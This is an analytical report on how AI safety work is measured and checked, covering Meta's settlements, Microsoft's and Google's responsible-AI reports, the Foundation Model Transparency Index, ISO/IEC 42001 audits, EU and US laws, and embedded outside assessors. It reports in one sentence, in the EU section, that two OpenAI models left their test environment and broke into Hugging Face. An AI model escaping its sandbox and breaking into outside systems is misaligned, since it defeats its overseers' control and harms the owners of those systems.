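Later that month, Meta settled a separate case with 51 attorneys general from other states and territories. Under the settlement, which a judge has approved, Meta will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years. Meta denied the allegations and did not admit liability, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Settlement With State Attorneys General*. The settlement also sets a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram for teenagers and blocks their access from midnight to 6 am. Only a parent can lift these restrictions.

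The judgment and the settlement also require Meta to measure some of its work, or let others do so:

| Requirement | Where it comes from | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent romantic or sexualised chatbot interactions with under-18s | New Mexico judgment | None specified |
| Have a person review users' reports of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours | New Mexico judgment | Activity |
| Improve the detection rate for new child sexual abuse material by at least 5% | New Mexico judgment | Effectiveness |
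| Respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours | Multistate settlement | Activity |
| Let an independent auditor assess how well the safety features work | Multistate settlement | Effectiveness |
| Regularly evaluate how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences | Multistate settlement, as Meta describes it | Outcome |

The detection target is imprecise. A company that now detects 60% of new material could reach it at 63% if the 5% is relative, or at 65% if it is in percentage points. The company also has to estimate how much material it misses, because the detection rate is the share of all new material that it finds.

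Meta's Community Standards Enforcement Reports, which publish estimates of how common violations of its content rules are, have a similar weakness. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that the reports measure Meta's ability to detect problems, not how common the problems are. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found the reports insufficient to inform the public about the risks to young users. Measuring violations also leaves out any harm that the rules allow, so a chatbot following the 2025 standards could have caused harm without a recorded violation.

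The evaluation of teenagers' experiences could avoid this problem if Meta asks them what happened instead of counting violations. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) says the company will draw on research and outside experts, but it gives no method and does not promise to publish the results. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says the auditor will have broad access to information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. As of early December 2026, no results from the evaluation or the auditor appear to be public.

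The auditor might not examine the chatbots, because neither California's summary nor Meta's lists a chatbot rule among the settlement's terms. New Mexico does have such a rule, but it is not part of the settlement. Judge Biedscheid refused New Mexico's request for a child-safety monitor because the proposed standards were too vague. Meta will file public compliance reports twice a year, according to New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), but the state will largely have to check for itself whether the chatbots comply. To test them independently of what Meta's own standards allow, investigators could, for example, open test accounts as teenagers, hold a fixed set of conversations and count how often a chatbot turns romantic.

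## What Microsoft's and Google's annual reports measure

Microsoft's and Google's annual reports on responsible AI contain many numbers, but hardly any of them concern harm. Meta, by contrast, tries to estimate in its enforcement reports how often people break its rules.

In July 2023, Microsoft committed to publishing a responsible-AI report every year, which went beyond the voluntary commitments that it and other AI companies made to the White House. The first edition came out in May 2024 and mostly covered 2023. Microsoft has now published three editions, enough to see which figures it keeps reporting and which it drops.

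### The main figures in Microsoft's 2026 report

| Figure | Period | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews | July 2025 to June 2026 | Activity |
| 450+ Sensitive Use reviews | July 2025 to June 2026 | Activity |
| Over 1,900 Sensitive Use submissions | Since 2019 | Activity |
| 100+ operations by the AI Red Team | 2025 | Activity |
| 99% of employees completed training | Latest edition of the course | Activity |
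| 11,000+ security submissions, of which 600+ became full AI safety or security cases | 2025 | Activity, with a weak signal about outcomes |
| "Only a very small number" of harmful images among 2,000+ from MAI-Image-2 | Before its launch in spring 2026 | Effectiveness, without a rate |
| No confirmed exploitation of a gap in Copilot's audit logs | Not stated | Outcome, as far as Microsoft could detect |

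Microsoft's nearly 2,500 reviews work out at about ten per working day, so the programme is clearly large. Microsoft doesn't say how long a review takes or how many of the products were high-risk. It variously describes the 2,500 as pre-release reviews of products or features, releases it assessed, and cases that teams submitted for expert guidance. A team can submit a case and never release the product, so it is unclear how many of the 2,500 reached users.

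The share of reviews that involved agents is less clear. In its summary of risk management, Microsoft says 30% of the 2,500 releases involved agents, which would mean about 750 releases. Elsewhere in the report, it says "over 30%" of the 450 Sensitive Use cases did, which would mean about 135 cases. Both could be true if the two groups happen to have a similar mix. But one may well be a mistake, and the two counts differ by a factor of more than five.

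Microsoft counts reviews from July to June but red-team operations by calendar year, so readers can't work out exactly what share of products the AI Red Team attacked. Very roughly, there was one operation for every 25 reviews.

The training figure comes from Trust Code, Microsoft's general course on business conduct, which covers responsible AI as one of several topics. Nearly everyone takes it because it is compulsory.

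The 2026 report does not appear to give a numerical failure rate or a before-and-after comparison for any safeguard. Microsoft more readily quantifies usefulness. For example, it reports that developers finished certain coding tasks 55% faster with GitHub Copilot and that 72% of its human resources advisers use Copilot every month.

### Which figures continue from year to year

| Measure | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
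|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI reviews | No total | 1,300+ in 2024 | Nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026 |
| Sensitive Use cases | 300 in 2023 | No total | 450+ in the year to June 2026 |
| Generative AI's share of Sensitive Use cases | Nearly 70% | 77% | Not given |
| AI Red Team operations | No total | 67 in 2024 | 100+ in 2025 |
| Employees who completed training | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Responsible-AI tools for customers | 30, with 100+ features | 30, with 155+ features | No total |

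Only the training figure appears in the same form every year, and it cannot show improvement because it has stayed at 99%. The red-team figures are the next easiest to compare because both cover a calendar year, and they show that operations rose by about half. But an operation might be a brief check of a small model or weeks of work on Copilot, and Microsoft doesn't give staff numbers or hours.

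Microsoft's generative AI reviews nearly doubled, though the two periods leave out the first half of 2025. The number may have risen because Microsoft released more products, split them into more features, or required reviews for changes that previously didn't need one. Microsoft noted in its 2025 report that many teams were upgrading the models inside existing applications or adding languages, so some cases were changes to products it had already reviewed.

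The missing total for Sensitive Use cases can be estimated from the cumulative totals. Teams submitted over 900 cases between 2019 and the first report, and have now submitted over 1,900. Subtracting the latest year's 450 leaves roughly 550 for the 18 months from January 2024 to June 2025, or about 370 a year. The annual number therefore seems to have risen from 300 to about 370 and then to 450. Although these totals are all rounded, Sensitive Use cases have probably grown more slowly than generative AI reviews. New products may have been less risky on average, or teams may have become less likely to refer them.

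A company's activity can appear to grow or shrink depending on which measure it reports. In 2024, Microsoft's AI and machine learning series held seven sessions on responsible AI, with 6,798 attendees in total. A similar programme had held more than 45 sessions in 2026 by the time of the latest report, but with a little over 4,000 attendees. Average attendance fell from about 970 per session to about 90. Small sessions may well teach people more, but neither figure shows whether they do.

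Other figures are missing from later reports. According to Microsoft's first report, its responsible-AI community grew from 350 people to over 400 in the second half of 2023. Later accounts describe the community's structure and training but give no headcount.

### Measured effects in the earlier reports

The first two reports contained a few measurements of effectiveness. For the 2024 edition, Microsoft worked with NewsGuard, an organisation of journalists that rates news sources, to test its image generator Microsoft Designer. NewsGuard tried to create images supporting well-known false stories about politics and elections. Of the 275 images it obtained, 12% had problematic content. Microsoft then improved its filters and instructions, repeated the test itself and found problematic content in 3.6%.

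If both tests used the same prompts, this is a fall from about 33 images to about 10. But Microsoft describes the second test as using the prompts "which had previously resulted in problematic content". If it used only those prompts, the 3.6% is a share of the original 12%, and the improvement was much larger. The overall rate would then be about 0.4%, assuming the other prompts still caused no trouble. Either way, the developers had already seen the prompts, so new ones would have been a better test.

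The same report gives results for Copilot Studio, which lets customers build their own assistants. After the team changed the model's instructions, the pass rate on relevant questions rose from 88.6% to 95.7%. The failure rate therefore fell by more than 60%, from 11.4% to 4.3%. The assistants also declined fewer questions, so refusing more often doesn't explain the gain.

The best example in Microsoft's 2025 report concerns Phi-4, a family of small language models. Testers found that a version that accepts speech guessed sensitive attributes from a speaker's voice, such as personality or country of origin, on 27% of test prompts. A system message telling it not to do this cut the rate to 0.4%. This is enough information for a developer to act on. Because Microsoft released the model openly, developers can also run it without the system message, and 27% is the more relevant figure for their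 users.

Microsoft's result for the earlier Phi-3 models is less informative because Microsoft gives no starting rate. The models produced 75% less harmful content on average after several rounds of testing and retraining.

### What the reviews changed

None of the three reports gives the number of reviews that changed, delayed or stopped a product. Microsoft gives examples of changes, such as the approval step for radiologists, but a few selected cases cannot show how reviews usually turn out.

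A more useful account might read: "Of 2,500 reviews, 1,900 required no change, 520 led to at least one new safeguard, 70 delayed a release and 10 ended in cancellation." These figures are invented, but Microsoft may already have real ones. In September 2024, it gave internal teams a dashboard that tracks whether products have completed their requirements. It is also building tools that combine risk assessments, test results and incident data so its leaders can follow trends.

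The number of cancellations would be hard to interpret. It could be low even if reviewers don't approve everything, because Microsoft tries to involve them early, and a team that hears in the first month that its idea is unacceptable may never submit it for release. It could be high because reviewers are strict or because product teams are careless. The number of added safeguards would be clearer, especially if Microsoft also reported how often a safeguard reduced failures in a later test.

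### Rates of harm in use

The reports also don't give a rate of harm per user or conversation, although Microsoft has some of the data needed to calculate one. It estimates that people ask more than 50 million health questions a day across its consumer products, including Bing and Copilot. If one answer in a million led someone to put off treatment they needed, that would affect 50 people a day.

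Microsoft's *Copilot Usage Report 2025* analysed 37.5 million conversations with identifying details removed, using automated classifiers so that no researcher read them. In nearly one in five conversations about health, users were assessing their own symptoms. A similar method could estimate how often answers contradict a reliable medical source, or how often Copilot gives the intended response when a user shows signs of self-harm.

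Microsoft could not measure everything. The harm from a bad answer happens after the conversation ends, and when a problem is rare, even a small classifier error rate can produce more false positives than real cases. Microsoft would need people to check a sample, which raises privacy questions. It could still publish an estimate, though these difficulties are a good reason to give a range instead of a precise rate.

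Copilot Health is a Microsoft service that combines users' questions with their medical records and data from wearable devices. Before its release, more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, judged its clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. The reporting on this testing has the same gap, since Microsoft gives the number of clinicians but not their ratings.

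### The 2025 security cases

The Microsoft Security Response Center investigates problems that researchers, customers and employees report. Its 2025 figures come closest to a count of things that went wrong. Microsoft divides the cases by impact into 13 categories, which the table groups.

| Group | Microsoft's categories | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected or not reproduced | Not a vulnerability 28.0%; not a safety harm 7.4%; could not reproduce 4.5% | 39.9% |
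| Data reaching the wrong people | Information disclosure | 21.3% |
| Harm from the AI itself | AI-derived harm | 13.0% |
| Other security problems | Spoofing 7.8%; elevation of privilege 5.6%; remote code execution 5.0%; tampering 2.1%; security feature bypass 1.9%; denial of service 0.6%; repudiation 0.1% | 23.1% |
| Weaknesses in extra layers of protection | Defence in depth | 2.7% |

About 40% of the cases did not lead to a confirmed problem under Microsoft's rules. Some of these reports were probably mistaken. But Microsoft also decides what counts, using its AI Bug Bar, which defines types of problem and their severity. Something the Bug Bar doesn't cover could harm a user, and the case would still be classed as "not a vulnerability". Microsoft says these cases partly reflect continuing work to clarify what counts as a vulnerability.

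The categories describe the type of impact but not its size. An "information disclosure" might expose one file title or thousands of medical records. The chart doesn't show how many people each problem affected, how long it lasted or whether anyone exploited it. Microsoft calls the underlying data "inherently noisy" and advises readers to treat the results as directional. Microsoft doesn't state the total number of cases, but it must be somewhat larger than 600, because the smallest share, 0.1%, would be less than one case out of 600.

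It is also unclear whether all 11,000 submissions concerned AI, because the centre handles security reports for other Microsoft products. If they did, about one in eighteen became a full case, but otherwise that ratio can't be used to judge the quality of AI reports.

Suppose next year's report lists 900 cases. That could be bad news or good news, because the number of reports depends on more than the number of problems:

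reports = existing problems × share that people find × share of those that they report

In a hypothetical example, a company's products have 1,000 flaws in the first year. Researchers find 20% of them and report half of those, which makes 100 reports. The next year there are 800 flaws, but researchers find 40% and again report half, which makes 160 reports. The number of reports rises by 60% even though there are 20% fewer flaws. Higher rewards for researchers or AI tools that search for flaws could cause such a rise in reports. Microsoft also added categories to its Bug Bar over the past year, which by itself could increase the count.

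Two independent searches can help separate these explanations. Suppose the internal red team finds 60 flaws and outside researchers find 50, with 20 in common. The outsiders found a third of the red team's flaws, so they may have found about a third of all flaws, which would put the total at 50 × 3 = 150. The two groups together found 90, leaving about 60 undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because both groups tend to find the flaws that are easiest to spot. But if Microsoft published the overlap every year, readers could better judge whether its products were getting safer.

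There is no earlier breakdown for comparison. The 2025 report describes the 2024 incidents in words and claims that none came from a malfunction or harmless use, and that all involved people deliberately misusing a product or trying to get past its security. But in March 2024, Shane Jones complained to Microsoft's board that Copilot Designer sometimes produced disturbing images nobody had asked for. Those images apparently did not meet Microsoft's threshold for an incident. The report's claim depends on that threshold, which Microsoft does not disclose.

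### The missing audit-log entries

Microsoft describes a security problem that outside researchers found in Copilot. Someone could use Copilot to access a file without leaving a record in the Unified Audit Log, which gives Microsoft 365 customers a central record of what users and administrators do. Microsoft says a separate internal logging system had captured the activity. The company searched more than 90 million security logs for customers who might be affected, found no evidence of customer harm or confirmed exploitation, and fixed the fault.

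Zack Korman, a security researcher, publicised a gap of this kind in August 2025. He had found that Copilot could leave no record if a user asked it to summarise a file without linking to it. He stressed that this could happen in ordinary work, with no attacker involved, and objected that Microsoft was not planning to tell customers that their logs might be incomplete.

The two accounts can both be accurate, because Microsoft looked for signs of an attack and Korman was concerned about the record itself. A hospital that must prove who opened a patient's file has a problem if the entry is missing, even if everyone who opened the file had a good reason. In its 2026 report, Microsoft treats the fault as a possible route for attackers. It does not say there how long the gap lasted, how many customers it identified as potentially affected or whether it told them.

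"No confirmed exploitation" also doesn't rule out exploitation. The figure of 90 million logs reflects the scale of Microsoft's search, but some misuse might look just like normal work in those logs. For example, an employee about to join a competitor could ask Copilot to summarise confidential plans. The finding does make a large, obvious attack unlikely. Microsoft could investigate only because it had kept a second record.

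### Google's report, principles and model cards

Google's reporting has the same imbalance. In its February 2026 report, Google counts at least 350 red-team exercises, which is a measure of activity. That count is not comparable with Microsoft's 100 operations because the Google team behind it tries to elicit harmful content, while Microsoft's team also looks for security flaws, and neither company defines a standard unit of work.

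Richardson and King (2026), in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, introduce Google's report as evidence that its approach is now "fully embedded" in product development and research. They describe testing led by human experts with help from automation, safeguards, and monitoring after launch, but give no failure rate for any of these. Their only figure for people affected measures a benefit, the 700 million people covered by flood forecasts. They argue that responsibility includes giving people access to useful tools as well as stopping bad outputs. That is a fair point, but the number of people covered by forecasts doesn't show how often Gemini gives dangerous advice.

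Richardson and King also call Google's AI Principles the "north star standards" for its research, products and business decisions. Google rewrote those principles in February 2025, when it released its previous annual report. The 2018 version listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The new version dropped the list. It calls for human oversight, due diligence, respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and an assessment of whether the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

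Google's leaders defended the change by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. They said companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. The new principles are harder to check, though someone who accepts that argument may still think they are better. Under the old list, an outsider could object that a project was a weapon, but now they have to dispute how Google weighed benefits against risks, usually without seeing its analysis.

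A count of reviews or red-team exercises would not show this change. Google could run as many reviews as before and pass the same share of projects, while approving projects that the old list would have ruled out. As with Meta's chatbot standards, readers can learn little from a compliance figure unless they know what the rule permits.

The timing of model cards is easier to check because it requires only two dates. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card on 16 April, about three weeks later. Critics complained about the delay and how little information the first card contained on safety testing. Google replied that the first release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it planned to publish documentation when the model became generally available.

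Delaying a model card is much easier to justify when a few hundred invited testers are using the model than when it is open to the public. A company may learn a lot from a limited release, and a card written too early could be out of date within weeks. But people who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in those three weeks had no card to consult, and they faced the same risks whatever Google called the release.

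The delay also led to a dispute over Google's voluntary commitments. In May 2024, sixteen AI organisations, including Google and Microsoft, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with the support of several governments. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking these commitments through its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said it was meeting them. The commitments call for public transparency but set no deadline in days, so each side could defend its interpretation.

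An annual count of published cards does not show whether they were published late. Microsoft's 20 application and platform cards, for example, could all have appeared on launch day or months afterwards. A company could report the median number of days between first public access and card publication, counting previews and experimental releases as public access.

### The case for reporting process

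Companies can reasonably argue that they publish so much about their processes because process is evidence of effort. Microsoft presents its reports as a way to share its practices, set goals and hold itself accountable. A company that reviewed no products and employed no red team would be unlikely to catch many problems, so it is informative that Microsoft reviews products and has a red team. Auditors can also verify activity counts fairly easily.

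Another argument is that customers want the information. In an IDC survey that Microsoft cites, over 30% of respondents named the lack of governance and risk-management solutions as the main barrier to adopting AI more widely. A bank setting up its own review board can learn more from a description of Microsoft's board than from an attack success rate.

The companies can also argue that a single score would mislead people. Attack success rates already depend heavily on how testers measure them, and a company-wide safety score would combine results from products as different as a radiology tool and an image generator. Developers might also try to improve the score while neglecting risks it leaves out.

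That last argument justifies not publishing one number for everything, but it doesn't justify describing a test result only as "a higher degree of resistance". For Phi-4, Microsoft needed only two percentages and a short explanation to give developers a clear reason to use the system message.

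## Outside scores, certificates and legal duties

Microsoft and Google choose which figures to publish in their annual reports. University researchers, auditors, international bodies and governments can look beyond those figures, and by late 2026 all of them were checking AI companies in some way. They inspect very different things, and few of them examine what happens to users.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

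A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that companies adapt for many products. Since 2023, a group of university researchers has scored developers of these models on how much they tell the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third and latest edition.

The score is based on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and labour behind a model, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 concern its release and use. The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven filled in a report, and the team compiled reports on another six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. Taking part mainly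 requires staff time, and one company that declined said its team was too busy. Microsoft also declined, so it has no score.

The Index's average score in 2025 was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The average fell partly because the test was harder. Only nine questions stayed the same, and the researchers tightened many of the others. Four companies were also new to the Index and scored poorly. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

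Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model's training, but it didn't in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the Index, while xAI and the image generator company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Meta lost 29 points in a year and the French developer Mistral lost 37. The averages also varied a lot by topic:

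| Topic | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Release process | 69% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 37% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Impact | 29% |
| Usage data | 25% |
| Properties of the training data | 15% |

The low score for impact is a little misleading, because the questions under that heading are not about harm. They cover, for example, which products use the model, how many people use those products, which governments have the largest contracts, and whether the company has assessed the benefits. A company could get every point without disclosing how often the model hurt anyone. The monitoring questions are more relevant to harm, since one concerns the disclosure of misuse incidents.

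Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had published tests of how well their safeguards work, and no company had released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat such tests.

The Index awards points for disclosure, whether the results are good or bad. A company that published an attack success rate of 40% would earn the same point as one that published 0.4%. IBM's score of 95 therefore means that outsiders can learn a great deal about its Granite model, but it doesn't measure whether the model is safe.

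The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers may ask harder questions than consumers do because they take on some of the model's risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one.

### Incidents, benchmarks and surveys in the AI Index

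The AI Incident Database, whose human editors accepted 362 cases in 2025, is one attempt to count harm directly. Stanford HAI also reports on a second, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD's software searches news in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. At that average rate, it would log about as many incidents in five weeks as the AI Incident Database accepted in a year. Both counts are rising, but the large gap between them shows how much the total depends on the method.

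If developers used the same tests, it would be easier to compare models before anything goes wrong. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven leading models had reported results on nine responsible-AI benchmarks, and most of the 63 possible results were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two benchmarks. Developers also run their own safety tests, but these are mostly different. Some differences are hard to avoid, because a good fairness test for a hiring tool may be useless for a medical one. Resistance to jailbreaks is easier to test in the same way across models, but reporting on it is still patchy.

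Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey also surveyed business leaders outside China. The share of businesses with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, while the share that reported an AI incident stayed at 8%. Among those with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%, and fewer companies rated their response as excellent.

As with the incident databases, wider use of AI and better detection could also explain the rise, so the rise alone is not enough to conclude that the policies don't work.

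### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit checks

In the same survey, 36% of respondents named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their responsible-AI work. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. ISO leaves audits to mostly private certification bodies, according to CEPA, a think tank that studies European policy.

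NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, sells such audits and describes the process:

1. The company compares its practices with the standard, fixes the gaps and asks for a quotation.
2. NSAI works out how long the audit should take. It starts from the number of employees who work on AI and adds time for complex systems or sensitive uses.
3. In stage 1, auditors read the documents and check that the company is ready.
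4. In stage 2, they examine whether the company has put the system into practice, whether it is effective, and whether it meets the standard.
5. If the company passes, auditors return for a surveillance audit, typically every year, and the company must renew its certificate every three years.

The company being audited pays for all this, so a strict auditor may lose the client. Financial audits have the same weakness. Accreditation bodies, which check the certifiers, are one protection. Another is ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard meant to help certifiers show that they are competent, consistent and reliable (IEC, 2025).

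Microsoft holds certificates for several products. The first, from March 2025, covered Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat product, and Microsoft says the certification body was Mastermind. In July 2025, Mastermind also certified Security Copilot and the models that Microsoft sells through its Foundry platform. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reports that Copilot passed again in 2026, its second audit in a row with no failures to meet the standard and no suggestions for improvement. Microsoft also added Copilot Studio to the certified system.

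Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* says the certificate gives customers additional assurance about how the company applies its Responsible AI Standard. That is fair, since an auditor may see internal records that the public can't. Customers can read the audit report on a Microsoft portal.

Certification of a management system does not certify how a product behaves. Suppose a company's rules require a prompt-injection test and a manager's signature before each release. The auditor picks 20 releases and finds a signed test report for each. The company could pass whether the attacks succeeded 1% or 30% of the time, if its own rules let the manager accept the result. A good auditor might ask why anyone approved a release with a 30% rate, but the standard sets no maximum attack success rate for every product.

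Five months after Microsoft received the first certificate, Zack Korman publicised the gap in Copilot's audit logs. The gap doesn't mean the auditors made a mistake, because a management system is supposed to help a company find and repair such faults, and Microsoft repaired this one. But a customer who took the certificate as proof that the logs were complete would have been wrong. CEPA likewise says that a certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

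The certificate also doesn't prove compliance with European law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match those of the quality management system that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The Commission therefore asked European standards bodies to write a separate standard, which they published in July 2026. Once the Commission recognises it, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act.

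### Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework

The Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023 under Japan's G7 presidency, produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire based on the code's 11 actions, so that companies could describe how they follow it. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the civil society group CAIDP, also counts 25 organisations in May 2026, so participation seems to have stalled after the first round.

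On 28 May 2026, the OECD launched version 2.0 of its framework for monitoring how the G7 Hiroshima AI Code is applied, with a simpler form aimed partly at small companies. OECD (2026) explains that model developers, application developers and deployers now get different questions, much as Microsoft's rebuilt Standard gives them different requirements. The new version also covers agents. More than 50 organisations promised to complete the new form, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Fayston Preparatory School. Anthropic had committed to the first version, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, but it was not on the May list.

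Companies write these reports themselves and attest that they are accurate. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that a company comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not verify the substance of its answers. The OECD can remove a company that gave false information, but somebody else would probably have to discover it first.

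The framework's main benefit is that companies answer the same questions every year, which Microsoft and Google don't do in their own reports. But the questions are about practices and policies, so a company can explain in detail how it handles incidents without disclosing how many it had.

### What the European Union makes companies publish

The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models legal duties, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and others signed the whole code. Meta didn't sign, and xAI signed only part of it.

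Most of what the code requires goes to the regulator or stays inside the company. Wan and colleagues point out that the Act demands little public disclosure from model developers. The main exception is a summary of the training data, which every developer must publish whether or not it signed the code. The code encourages companies to consider publishing other documents but can't require them to.

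Some of the code's organisational requirements would be familiar to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers a commitment that requires companies to decide who oversees serious risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. Companies must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power.

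Signatories of the code scored about 11 points higher on the Transparency Index than other companies. The code probably didn't cause this, because it came out partway through the scoring and fines were not yet possible. One of the Index's leaders helped write the code, but the researchers don't credit the code with the difference.

Fines have been possible since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports a maximum of 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to correct a problem and restrict the model's availability. The power to evaluate models matters most here because it would let a public authority measure effectiveness itself instead of relying on a company's measurements.

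The AI Office has begun to use its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

EU regulators have a lot to catch up on. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The Commission has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Its unit that evaluates models is small for the number of models it might have to test (Stan, 2026,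 *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The Act's rules for high-risk products, as opposed to the models underneath, will apply later. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. National authorities will do much of the enforcement. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

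### California's two laws

Two California laws took effect on 1 January 2026. The first, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. This could help an author who suspects that a company used their books, but it gives users very little information about how often the product fails.

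The second law, SB 53, concerns the most capable models. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes those assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

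SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Starting in 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. The summary would be an outcome measure collected under a legal duty, which is rare among the checks described here. But the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An office assistant emailing a payroll file to a stranger would fall far below that threshold.

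### How many reports New York City's law produced

New York City's Local Law 144 has required a specific kind of report for longer, so there is some evidence on whether companies produce it. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose among job candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

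The audit gets closer to outcomes than an ISO certificate does, because the auditor calculates how the tool treats different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate for one group ÷ selection rate for the most often selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The city sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool. The employer or the tool's vendor normally pays the auditor.

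*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, describes how 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Employers make that decision themselves and don't have to publish it, so an outsider can't distinguish a company with nothing to report from one that ignored its duty. An employer with a bad result may even find it safer to publish nothing and argue that the law doesn't apply.

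A later state review suggests that the lack of published audits was partly due to weak enforcement, and not only to a badly drawn definition. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

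Some regulators can demand documents that companies haven't published. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

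Consumer protection law lets the agency compare what a company promised with what it did. Investigators could ask for the test results behind claims such as "a higher degree of resistance". This may not help the public much in the short run, because investigators usually keep such documents confidential and an inquiry can end without a case. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be costly and might lead the company to change how it designs its models.

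### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have voluntarily given outsiders internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its own employees'. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

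OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They too publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
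| Control over publication | No veto, but narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |

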